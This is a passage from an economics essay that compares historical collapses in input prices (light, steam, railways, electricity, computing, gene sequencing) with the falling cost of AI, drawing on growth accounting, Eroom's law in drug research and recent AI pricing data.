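The simplest explanation is that businesses did not yet own enough computers to matter. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and still only 2.3% in 2000, according to Nordhaus.

The growth accounts support this view and suggest that there was not much of a paradox. From 1974 to 1990 IT accounted for half of the growth in output per hour, and total growth was low because everything else added so little. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of IT so soon, given that steam took about 80 years to have its main effect.

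However, the accounts rest on the assumption that a dollar invested in computers earns the same net return as a dollar invested in anything else, so they cannot show whether firms were wasting their money. Early studies found no link between IT spending and productivity even when they compared individual firms, which a small national stock of computers cannot explain. Later research was more favourable, and a 2007 review that Coyle and Hampton cite found reasonable evidence that firms using more IT were more productive. A small stock also cannot explain the slowdown after 2004, when businesses owned far more computers than they had in 1987.

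#### Missing output

Official statistics may also have missed much of what computers produced, and there is good evidence of errors in the price indexes. The official index for microprocessors barely fell in 2012, whereas an index that Byrne and colleagues helped to develop fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. They also found official prices rising for custom software and for many kinds of medical and industrial equipment that contain many chips, although one would expect cheaper chips to make that equipment cheaper. Many online services are free, so their value to users barely appears in GDP.

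Errors of this kind would have to be enormous to explain the slowdown. The IT industries never accounted for as much as 7% of business output. To account for the 1.5-point drop in growth after 2004, statisticians would have had to understate those industries' annual growth by at least 21 percentage points more than before. Correcting the price of chips would not explain much of the drop either, because most chips go into other products. If an American computer maker buys cheaper American chips, the correction mainly moves productivity growth from the computer maker to the chipmaker. Mismeasurement probably makes IT's contribution look too small both before and after 2004, but it does not explain the sudden slowdown well.

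#### Unrecorded investment

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of the delay to investments that statisticians do not count. A firm that buys computers must also redesign its work, retrain its staff and write new procedures. These changes may pay off for years, as a machine does, but the accounts treat most of the cost as an ordinary expense.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a day, and it assigns ten of them to reorganize the business. Recorded output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, even though those ten are producing something valuable. When the new system is ready, all 100 return to their usual jobs and make 115 units a day. Productivity then appears to rise by 28%, because the accounts leave out the investment that made the increase possible. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call this dip and rise a productivity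 J-curve. Across the economy, measured productivity growth is too low while unrecorded investment is growing faster than the stock of capital it has built up, and too high later, when that investment slows and firms collect the returns.

Productivity growth outside the IT industries surged from 1995 to 2004, as one would expect if firms were finally benefiting from reorganization. Syverson, in *Will history repeat itself?*, finds that productivity growth in the IT era has followed a path similar to that of the electrical era, including a slowdown at roughly the same stage as the one from 2004 to 2012. After that slowdown, growth in the electrical era sped up again.

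Coyle and Hampton also favour an explanation based on reorganization. They argue that the cost of computing power cannot have held growth back, because it kept falling quickly until about 2015, a decade after productivity slowed. The timing is less clear than they suggest, because by their own estimates the cost of ordinary processors fell only about half as fast each year after 2005 as it had before.

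The main weakness of the J-curve is that it can fit almost any productivity record, since slow growth can mean that firms are investing and fast growth that they are benefiting from earlier investment. Testing it requires an independent measure of how much firms spend on reorganizing, which the national accounts do not provide. The hoped-for recovery was also slow to arrive, and in 2023, nearly two decades after the slowdown began, Coyle and Hampton still described productivity growth as apparently stalled.

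### Computers' shrinking share of income

According to Nordhaus, the amount of computing available per hour of work grew about a trillionfold between the mid-twentieth century and 2005. But computers' share of US business income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, so by the cost-share test they have behaved like a complement.

Jones and Tonetti, who also calibrate one simulation of future growth to the computer industry, use an elasticity of 0.3. The fall in the share is much too small to imply such a low elasticity by itself. If the price of computers fell a hundredfold, as the price of processing did from 2000 to 2022, the share's decline from 4.3% to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.92. If the price of whole computers fell only tenfold, it implies 0.84. With an elasticity of 0.3, a hundredfold fall in price would have reduced the share to about 0.2%.

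New uses could account for the difference, because they raise computers' share while falling prices reduce it. The growth accounts fit this explanation well. They show that IT raised output per hour by about 42% from 1974 to 2012. If the elasticity were 0.3 and the set of uses were fixed, an input with a 5% share could have added only about 11%, even with the extra investment that follows.

If computers became another hundred times cheaper, starting from a 4.3% share, output would rise by about 18% under the reading with an elasticity of 0.92 and by about 6% under the reading with an elasticity of 0.3. In the second case, any further gain would depend on people finding new things for computers to do.

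Computers' share of income may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to substitution. Statisticians can't observe how much income a firm's computers earn, so they estimate it. As Oliner and Sichel explain, they assume that each dollar of computers must earn enough to cover a normal return, depreciation, taxes and the expected fall in computer prices. Leaving taxes aside, if the normal return is 5%, depreciation is 30% and prices are falling by 20% a year, each dollar of computers must earn 55 cents a year. If prices start falling by only 5% a year, it must earn only 40 cents. This change alone would reduce a 4.3% share to 3.1%, even if the value of businesses' computers stayed the same relative to business income. Coyle and Hampton cite research showing that IT prices fell more slowly after 2005, so slower progress may explain a good part of the decline.

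Higher markups could also lower the share, because profits increase total income without changing what firms spend on computers. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming perfect competition. But for markups to explain the whole decline, pure profit would have had to rise from zero to 30% of business income, which seems far too much.

Cloud computing is probably not the main cause. When a firm rents computing from Amazon instead of owning servers, Amazon's servers still count as American business capital if they are in the United States. Renting therefore moves computers from one industry's accounts to another's but keeps them in the national total. The total would fall if American firms rented servers abroad, or if sharing let businesses do the same work with fewer machines.

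A shift in spending from machines to software seems more important. By Oliner and Sichel's broader measure, which includes software and communications equipment, IT's share of income rose from 3.3% in 1974–90 to 6.3% in 1996–2001. Byrne and colleagues report that the software industry's share of business output was higher in 2004–12 than in either earlier period, while hardware's share was falling. Some of the income that computers seem to have lost may therefore have gone to software. Even the broader measure leaves out part of what firms pay to use computers, because the accounts treat much of the spending on collecting and organizing data as an everyday cost.

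## Gene sequencing and the cost of new drugs

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 170,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, much further than the cost of computing did. Light, steam and railways mainly helped people produce and move goods. Sequencing is mainly an input to research, so it is a closer precedent for using cheap machine cognition in research. In drug development the precedent is discouraging. From 1950 to 2010, while sequencing and many other laboratory tools improved enormously, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold. One likely reason is that companies remained poor at predicting which drugs would work in patients.

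### The cost of a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or chemical letters. To sequence it, laboratories break the DNA into pieces, read the bases in each piece, and use software to fit the pieces together. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the first human genome, finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The institute also tracked costs at the laboratories it funded, and *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) gives the results up to the last entry in 2022.

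| Date | Cost per genome | Cost per million bases |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | $5,292 |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $397 |
| January 2010 | $46,774 | $0.52 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | $0.09 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $0.014 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $0.006 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 13-fold in the first six years, about 930-fold in the next four, and only 14-fold in the decade after that. The collapse began when laboratories adopted machines that read huge numbers of short pieces of DNA at once. Short pieces are harder to fit together, so NHGRI assumed that laboratories had to read each base 30 times on average, instead of six, to get a usable genome. The cost of reading a base therefore fell five times as far as the cost of a genome.

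NHGRI estimated these figures for a standard genome from the cost per base, even when the laboratories were mostly sequencing other species. They include labour, chemicals and machines, but not quality control, assembly or interpretation of the results.

The price of sequencing a genome has kept falling since 2022. Illumina (2025), the leading maker of sequencing machines, put it at around $200, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October. Companies include different things in these prices. A full genome, with the chromosomes from each parent assembled separately, costs about $5,000, according to the geneticist Adam Phillippy in a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026).

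NHGRI spent $199 million on its sequencing centres in 2002 and $60 million in 2020, although their annual output grew about 120,000-fold. This suggests that sequencing's share of costs fell, as we would expect if it were a complement to other inputs rather than a substitute for them. The evidence is weak, because it covers only one funder, and cheap sequencing also drew in hospitals, companies and smaller laboratories.

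### Fewer drugs per research dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors described the decline in drug research productivity and named it Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for every billion dollars companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a roughly hundredfold decline over 60 years.

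Meanwhile, nearly everything that scientists thought would help drug discovery had improved. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per person per year. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, although most of the fall in its cost came too late to affect drugs approved by 2010.

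The 2012 paper proposed four causes of the decline, including the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell a new song if it had to be better than the Beatles and all their old records were free. Similarly, new drugs compete with good old ones that remain effective and become cheap when their patents expire. A company has little to gain from a slightly better treatment for high blood pressure, so research moves to diseases that are harder to treat.

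Regulators have also become more cautious. Each drug disaster leads to stricter rules, which officials seldom relax. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, for example, a 1962 US law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

The third proposed cause was a tendency to "throw money at it". Drug research had been profitable in the past and being first to market was valuable, so companies added staff and projects that did little to increase output.

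The last cause was too much faith in basic research and brute force. Companies came to rely on choosing a protein that seemed to matter in a disease and testing vast numbers of molecules against it. This made the early steps much more efficient, but molecules that passed them still failed in patients.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Only the last is about the value of cheaper research tools, and the others could have hidden real gains from those tools. Economists have found falling research productivity in many other industries, so causes specific to medicine may not be the whole explanation.

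### A partial recovery

The decline in output per dollar of research spending stopped around 2010. The FDA approved about 23 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 38 a year in the 2010s. Research spending also grew, so output per dollar improved less than approvals did. Still, Michael Ringel, Scannell and two co-authors concluded in 2020 that output per dollar had been rising. Even if it doubled, that would undo only nine years of the earlier decline.

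The recovery began just as sequencing became cheap, but Scannell and Bosley attribute the increase in approvals to better laboratory models of particular cancer subtypes and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Genetic tests helped by identifying the patients whose disease matched the model.

Cheap sequencing is unlikely to have led to many approved drugs yet by revealing new targets, the proteins or other molecules that a drug acts on. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) report in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drug programmes that began from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years from the discovery to reach their first trial and 21 years to win approval. At that pace, a discovery made in 2010 would lead to an approved drug in about 2031.

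### Better tests or more tests

Scannell and Bosley built a simple model to explain how research tools could improve so much while results got worse. Each candidate drug has two scores, one for how it performs in a laboratory test and one for how it would perform in patients. The correlation between the scores is the test's predictive validity, which is 1 if the test ranks candidates perfectly and 0 if it is useless. A company develops only candidates whose test score exceeds a threshold, and it can set a higher threshold if it can test more candidates.

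If *Y* is the test score, *R* is the score in patients, and *y* and *r* are the two thresholds, then

share of chosen candidates that succeed = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) ÷ P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

The model assumes both scores follow a normal distribution. The table shows its results for a case in which 1% of all candidates would succeed in patients.

| Predictive validity | Success rate, choosing the best 1 in 1,000 | Success rate, choosing the best 1 in 10,000 |
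|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

With a validity of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Raising the validity to 0.5 increases the success rate slightly more, with no extra candidates. A company that kept the weaker test would need to screen roughly 20 times as many candidates to match that. When validity is only 0.1, testing ten times as many candidates has almost no effect on the success rate. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in validity, which many researchers would consider too small to notice, could sometimes offset a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

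They also asked whether several mediocre tests could replace one good one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidates would succeed and that each test passes 10 of every 100. A single test with a validity of 0.9 passes about seven of the ten good candidates, so the company must screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. It must screen 33 with two tests of validity 0.7, and 70 with three tests of validity 0.6. Each extra test rejects some good candidates along with the bad, and candidates that pass all three are still less likely to succeed than those that pass the single good test.

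Scannell and Bosley suggest that average validity has fallen because a test that predicts well leads to effective drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers also tried many compounds directly on patients. They could test fewer compounds this way than in dishes of cells, but the results were far more informative.

The model shows that a small fall in validity could explain the decline, but not that such a fall occurred. Estimates of validity are educated guesses, because measuring how well a laboratory test predicts results in people would require giving them thousands of untested molecules. There is plenty of other evidence that early research is unreliable. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that 75% to 90% of preclinical results in leading journals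 fail when other laboratories repeat the experiments.

### What genetics has added

Genetic evidence may raise predictive validity because it comes from people. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's product might prevent it. Minikel and colleagues compared 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease against a large collection of genetic findings. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trial to the market. The advantage was greatest in later trials, which test whether a drug works.

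About 10% of programmes that enter trials end in approval. Few have genetic support, so if those that do are 2.6 times as likely to succeed, the success rates are roughly 24% with support and 9% without. If every programme had genetic support, companies would get about 2.4 times as many drugs from the same number of programmes. That would be very valuable, but it would reverse only about 11 years of Eroom's law.

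The true gain from choosing targets by their genetics could be smaller, because most of the genetic support in the study emerged after companies had chosen the target. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises this objection to earlier studies of the same kind. But King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from diseases caused by a single gene also predicted later successes.

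Genetic links are also much better at sorting existing drug programmes than at producing new ones. Larger studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Seven of the 12 marketed types of diabetes drug then had genetic support, up from five. But only two of the 645 newly associated genes were targets of marketed drugs.

Companies have not used this evidence much. Only 4.8% of target–disease pairings now in trials have genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development. Cheap sequencing is also only partly responsible for the evidence. Most large studies of common diseases use chips that check selected positions in the genome, and Minikel and colleagues left out nearly all studies that sequenced whole genomes or all the genes.

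Counting new drugs leaves out other benefits of cheaper sequencing. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe how falling costs made it practical to study the microbes that live in the human body, compare tumours with healthy tissue, and search systematically for the causes of rare inherited diseases. But interpretation lags behind the data in these areas too. According to Phillippy, doctors may still fail to find the genetic cause in more than half of the rare disease cases they investigate.

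### Which bottlenecks more thinking could relieve

Of the bottlenecks in drug research, machine cognition seems best placed to relieve the lack of knowledge. About nine in ten programmes that enter trials fail, and failures account for most of the cost of drug research. If companies could predict the successes perfectly, the cost of trials per approved drug would fall by at most tenfold, enough to reverse about 30 years of Eroom's law. AI systems could look for patterns in past trials, suggest better laboratory models and find conflicts between published results. But someone must still check the predictions against what happens in patients. In mathematics, where AI systems have recently solved famous open problems, a computer can check a proof without any such experiment.

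Trials and review take about eight years, judging by the average lags that Minikel and colleagues cite (13 years to a first trial and 21 to approval). If better research cut the first 13 years to one, a new drug would still take about nine years. More effective drugs would need smaller trials, since doubling a drug's effect typically cuts the number of patients required to about a quarter. Companies could also run more trials at once if they had the money and could recruit the patients. But a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years, however good the analysis.

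Regulation partly determines how long trials take, because regulators decide how much evidence a company must collect. Machine cognition could prepare applications and review data faster, which would save months or perhaps a year or two. Accepting smaller or shorter trials means deciding how much risk the public should bear. Regulators might accept such trials if computer predictions proved reliable, but companies would first have to run enough conventional trials to show that the predictions were reliable.

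## What the six cases share and where they differ

The size of a fall in price poorly predicts the growth that follows. DNA sequencing became 170,000 times cheaper and artificial light about 3,200 times cheaper, but economists have not detected an effect on national growth from either. Electric power became only about five times cheaper, yet Crafts credits it with raising American output by 18% in 30 years. How much of the economy used the input, and what people reorganized to use it, mattered more than the fall in price.

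### The cases side by side

The growth column gives the percentage points added each year at the peak, then the total gain over the period. An asterisk marks a figure that should not be compared with others in its column.

| Input and period | Fall in price | Cost share, start to end | Contribution to growth | Lag to peak effect | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, Britain, 1800–2000 | 3,200-fold | 0.5% to 0.2%, with about 2% in 1900 | About 0.05; 8–12%* | None detected | Small share of spending, then satiation |
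| Stationary steam engines, Britain, 1760–1910 | 15-fold | 0.1% to 2.2% | 0.14; 10% | 80–100 years, counting railways and ships | Engines that wasted coal |
| Railways, Britain, 1830–1910 | About 4-fold | 1% to 6% | 0.26; 12% | 20–40 years | Time to build the network |
| Railways, United States, 1839–1910 | 10-fold, before inflation* | Near zero to 6% in 1890 | 2.7–27% of GDP in 1890* | No estimate | Time to build the network |
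| Electric power, United States, 1892–1929 | 5-fold by 1920 | 0.9% on average | 0.98; 18% | About 40 years | Factory layout and the slow spread of cheap power |
| Information technology (IT), United States, 1974–2012 | 4.3 million-fold for a calculation* | 3.3% to 6.3% by 2001 | 1.5; 42% | About 50 years from 1950 | Reorganizing firms |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2022 | 170,000-fold | Unknown | No estimate | Unknown | Predicting which drugs work in patients |

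The growth figures for steam, British railways, electricity and IT all come from growth accounting, so they are roughly comparable, though only the electricity figure includes spillovers. Crafts puts an upper limit on steam's spillovers by crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860, which adds 0.22 points a year. His estimate for IT in 1974–90 also depends on how IT is defined, falling from 0.69 points to 0.46 when software and communications equipment are left out.

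The electricity figure looks too high for another reason. Crafts assumes that the owners of electric utilities received 2.4% of national income, but he also puts the utilities' whole output at 0.9% of total output, and these figures cannot both be right. He concedes that his 1925 data bias the estimate for the full period upwards. Capping the owners' share at 0.9% would reduce the gain over 30 years from 18% to about 14%.

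The lags depend on the starting date. In his working paper, Crafts counted about 80 years from Watt's engine to steam's peak, while the published version gives about a hundred. Starting from Newcomen's engine would add roughly 50 years. IT's lag of 50 years is longer than electricity's, but Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution*, describes IT's gains as unusually fast because IT was already adding a good deal to growth in the 1970s, long before its peak.

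The cost shares also measure different things. For steam, the share is engine owners' income; for the British railways, it is revenue; and for light, it is spending on light. Even so, in every case with a long record, the share rose for decades while the price fell. It later fell for light and computers. A rising share in the early decades is therefore weak evidence that an input is a substitute whose gains will keep growing, because the share also rose at first for inputs that later behaved like complements.

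### Testing the formula

The next table applies the formula for a large fall in price to each input's early cost share and price decline, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and then of 1. The formula covers only the benefit of a cheaper input. The fifth column shows the formula's closest counterpart in the growth accounts, the productivity growth of the industries that supply the input. The last column adds the extra capital that firms installed and, for electricity, spillovers.

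| Input | Share used | Formula, σ = 0.3 | Formula, σ = 1 | Historians, lower costs only | Historians, all effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Steam engines | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4% | 10% |
| British railways | 1% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 6% | 12% |
| Electric power | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2% | 18% |
| IT | 3.3% | 5% | 66% | 18% | 42% |

*Total gain in output, or in output per worker or per hour, over each period.*

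The formula does badly for steam because steam spread slowly. In 1760 almost nobody used it, so its share of income was tiny, and under the formula that share cannot grow when σ is 1 or below. Part of the fall in price also came before steam was widely used. Steam power became about three times cheaper between 1760 and 1800, but this was worth only 0.2% of output, because a mill that still ran on water gained nothing from a better steam engine. If the whole fifteenfold fall had come when steam took 2.2% of income, it would have been worth about 6% of output, compared with the actual 4%.

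For electricity, the formula's result is close to the historians' estimate of the effect of lower costs, partly because the share is an average for the whole period. The estimate for all effects is about ten times larger because it includes extra investment and the rearrangement of factories, which the formula leaves out.

The two results for IT, 5% and 66%, are too far apart to be useful. The higher one is exaggerated because the prices of software and whole computers fell much less than the price of a calculation.

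There is no independent estimate for light to test the formula against. The 8% to 12% in the first table comes from the same formula, with the share updated each century. Little of that gain would show up in measured growth, because official price indexes missed most of the fall in price.

For American railways, the formula has to be run in reverse, to find how much output would have been lost without them. Rail freight cost about 6% of GDP in 1890. If shippers had paid twice as much to use wagons and boats, as in the earlier example of a farm 40 miles from a river, output would have been 4% to 5% lower. Fogel's upper limit for the loss across all freight was 4.7%. If wagons had been the only alternative, at 37 times the price of rail, the loss would have been between 19% and 53%. The result depends heavily on the alternative to rail, as Fogel's own estimates did. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculated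 in their working paper that losing the railways would have cut the value of farmland by 64%, and that better country roads would have prevented only a fifth of that loss.

The formula does not give a 27% loss from a doubling of freight costs at any plausible value of σ. Hornbeck and Rotemberg get 27% by dropping the formula's assumptions that inputs are worth what they cost and that the workforce stays the same size.

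Sequencing's share of national spending is unknown, but the same logic applies within a drug company. If sequencing took 1% of the research budget, making it free would let the company do about 1.4% more research at σ = 0.3. As with electric motors, the larger potential gain comes from using the other inputs better, here by using genetic evidence to choose drug targets.

### Why growth stayed at 2%

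US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, or roughly twentyfold. Jones's list of what Americans adopted in that time, quoted in Conversable Economist, includes electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. None of them changed the long-run growth rate. Even after the Great Depression, income returned to trend in about a decade.

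The straight line shows that no technology raised growth permanently, but a temporary boost would be hard to see on the chart. A decade of growth at 3% instead of 2% leaves income 10% higher, which is only about a thirtieth of the height of a chart covering a twentyfold rise. Electricity in the 1920s and IT after 1995 each gave a boost of about that size.

One explanation for the steady rate is that each technology mattered less than people think. Each gave a one-time boost to output, spread over several decades, and much of the money and talent that went into it would otherwise have produced something nearly as good. Fogel took this view of the railways, concluding that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century."

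Jones suggests another explanation. The easy improvements to any technology come first, and later ones are harder to find, so growth would have faded without new technologies. In an interview introduced by McDowell (2026), he says that growth would have slowed dramatically if engines and semiconductors had not followed electricity. He calls this a hypothesis. In his slides (Jones, 2025), he names it the Red Queen theory, because the economy has to run faster and faster just to keep growing at 2%.

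Both explanations are compatible with AI leaving growth at about 2%. Without AI, the economy would do nearly as well if Fogel's view holds generally, but growth would probably decline if Jones's hypothesis is right.

Growth accounts alone cannot settle the question. Crafts finds that steam and railways accounted for 24% of British growth in GDP per person from 1830 to 1860, electricity for 28% of American growth from 1899 to 1929, and IT for 56% from 1996 to 2000. Growth would have been much lower without these contributions if nothing had replaced them. But the dispute is over what the same investment would have earned elsewhere, and Crafts's figures don't subtract that.

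Periods between major technologies are a better test, because growth should slow when an old technology is exhausted and the next is not ready. Crafts rejects some economists' view that this happened in Britain between steam and electricity, because the fading of steam took only about 0.1 percentage points off productivity growth and statistical tests show at most a slight weakening in the trend. The recent American record fits Jones's hypothesis better. According to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025), output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% afterwards. ITIF thinks the exhaustion of older technologies is perhaps the best explanation, but admits that the cause is unclear.

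Jones and Tonetti model what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already performed. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared, leaving less than 0.2% a year. This supports the idea that growth fades without new uses, but the number is fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. When they halved the rate of automation, they found that machines improved faster than people by at least 0.1 percentage points a year, down from 3.6, but they don't report how much growth would be lost in that case. They also hold the pace of invention fixed, although researchers would probably have worked on other things.

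Economists could get more direct evidence by measuring, in many industries, how much research it takes each year to achieve a given improvement in one technology. If that amount rises everywhere, as it did in drug development until about 2010, then steady growth has depended on ever more research and a supply of new fields. Economists could also compare places that received a technology early with places that received it late for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, American industries near hydroelectric plants kept their advantage for decades. But such comparisons measure the gain from having electricity when other places lack it, and cannot show what inventors would have done in a world without it.

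Jones's hypothesis seems more convincing for the period since 1970 than for the nineteenth century. IT accounted for a large part of growth in those years, and growth slowed sharply when IT's contribution fell.

### A small and selected sample

Economists study steam, railways, electricity and computing because these technologies are famous for changing the economy. Light and sequencing became famous for how far their prices fell, and they are the two cases without a detectable effect on growth. We would expect this pattern if the other four entered the sample because their effects were large. Economists rarely estimate the growth effects of inputs that became much cheaper but changed little, so the typical effect of a price collapse is probably smaller than these cases suggest.

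The cases also overlap. Railways ran on steam, power stations used steam turbines, electricity made light cheaper, and laboratories need computers to assemble a genome. Adding up their contributions would be double counting, and six linked cases are weaker evidence than six separate ones. Nearly all the growth estimates come from Britain or the United States while each was the leading economy, so they provide little evidence about countries that adopted the same technologies later.

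People can also draw opposite forecasts from the same history by choosing a different series or time span. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that many disputes about the future of AI are disputes over this choice. It describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Like Jones, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he expects each new one to rise more steeply than the last. Jones's 150 years of income data show new technologies succeeding old ones, but not this steepening.

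The most serious limitation is that none of these inputs could do most of what workers do. The largest share in the comparison table is about 6%, while labour earns about 65% of US business income. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, the closest precedents are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, when the pace of growth itself changed. Kishtainy thinks comparisons with ordinary technologies would still be useful, because so much of the economy is physical, and a machine that took it over would have to cut hair and calm crying toddlers as well as write and calculate.

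## Machine cognition so far: prices, spending and measured effects

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has recently fallen about five- to tenfold a year. DNA sequencing is the only historical input that became cheaper that fast, and it did so for only about four years. Spending on AI has risen anyway, because customers keep moving to better models and giving them longer tasks. AI has made some kinds of work much more productive, but its effect on national productivity is still hard to detect.

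### The price of a fixed level of performance

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at each date for the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on a standard test. In November 2022 a million tokens from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cost $20. By October 2024 a Google model that scored higher on the same test cost $0.07, a 286-fold fall in under two years. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score to be matched. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

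A price per token has the same flaw as a price per candle, because customers want answers, not tokens. Many newer models reason by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for every step. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year.

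Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range and notes that the earlier estimates left out reasoning models. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, a newer one needed 5 million. Each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall over a year.

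How fast prices fall depends heavily on how hard the task is. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. One likely reason is that the first model to reach a high score is usually large and inefficient, and developers then train smaller models to imitate it. They had already made most of those savings for easy questions. Epoch AI cautions that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. The price of useful work has therefore probably fallen less than these figures suggest. The estimate for software engineering is based on only 13 observations and is consistent with no fall.

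The table compares these rates with the historical cases.

| Input | Period | Time for the price to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power, Britain | 1760–1910 | 128 years |
| Light, Britain | 1800–1900 | 66 years |
| Electric power, United States | 1892–1920 | 40 years |
| Computing | 1980–2006 | 3.6 years |
| Sequencing a genome | 2007–12 | 1.4 years |
| A fixed level of AI performance | 2024–25 | 1 to 1.4 years |

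The cost of sequencing fell much more slowly after 2012, and the cost of AI could do the same. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for the science questions imply that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 1.4 a year, better software and training by 3.2, and stronger competition by about 1.2. Hardware has the longest record of steady improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If the other savings ran out and hardware kept improving at that rate, a tenfold fall in price would take nearly six years.

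MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* shows how much AI has depended on the earlier fall in the cost of computing. Training a current leading model costs about $105 million in computing. It would have cost $12 billion on 2012 hardware, and tens of millions of times today's world GDP on 1946 hardware.

Prices per token have fallen more slowly than the cost of a fixed level of performance. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that per-token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These are declines of 47% and 36% a year, about as fast as computing became cheaper between 1980 and 2006. Much of the faster fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance has come from models that do more with each token.

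### Why the bill can still rise

The cost of running the best available model has risen about 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching last year's best has collapsed. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example. If computing for AI becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much of it, the better result costs ten times as much. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle for a record score on one reasoning test. Gundlach and colleagues associate higher spending per question with roughly half of the progress on the science questions, but with much less of the progress on mathematics and software engineering.

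A company's AI bill should therefore shrink quickly if it gives AI the same work every year, but may grow if it always wants the best answer. Total spending depends on how many customers are in each group, and so far most seem to have responded to lower prices by buying better models.

### Demand for cheaper models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines purchases through Microsoft and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen by a factor of about a thousand, yet the average price customers paid per token had barely changed. Open models, which anyone may run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar quality but accounted for less than 30% of tokens. According to the published version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*,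 the median quality score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues also used daily price differences between companies that sell the same model to estimate the elasticity of demand. They found it was just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and spending hardly changes. Some of that increase must come from customers switching sellers, so the short-run response of the whole market is probably weaker. Over several years it could be stronger, because developers need time to build products around cheap AI. OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), found that overall demand responded little to price, but that total use of some very cheap models rose sharply as developers built them into many products.

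Businesses' annual spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Demirer and colleagues cite. AI companies' own costs have risen too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That figure includes the cost of developing new models as well as running existing ones.

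### What the rising cost share shows

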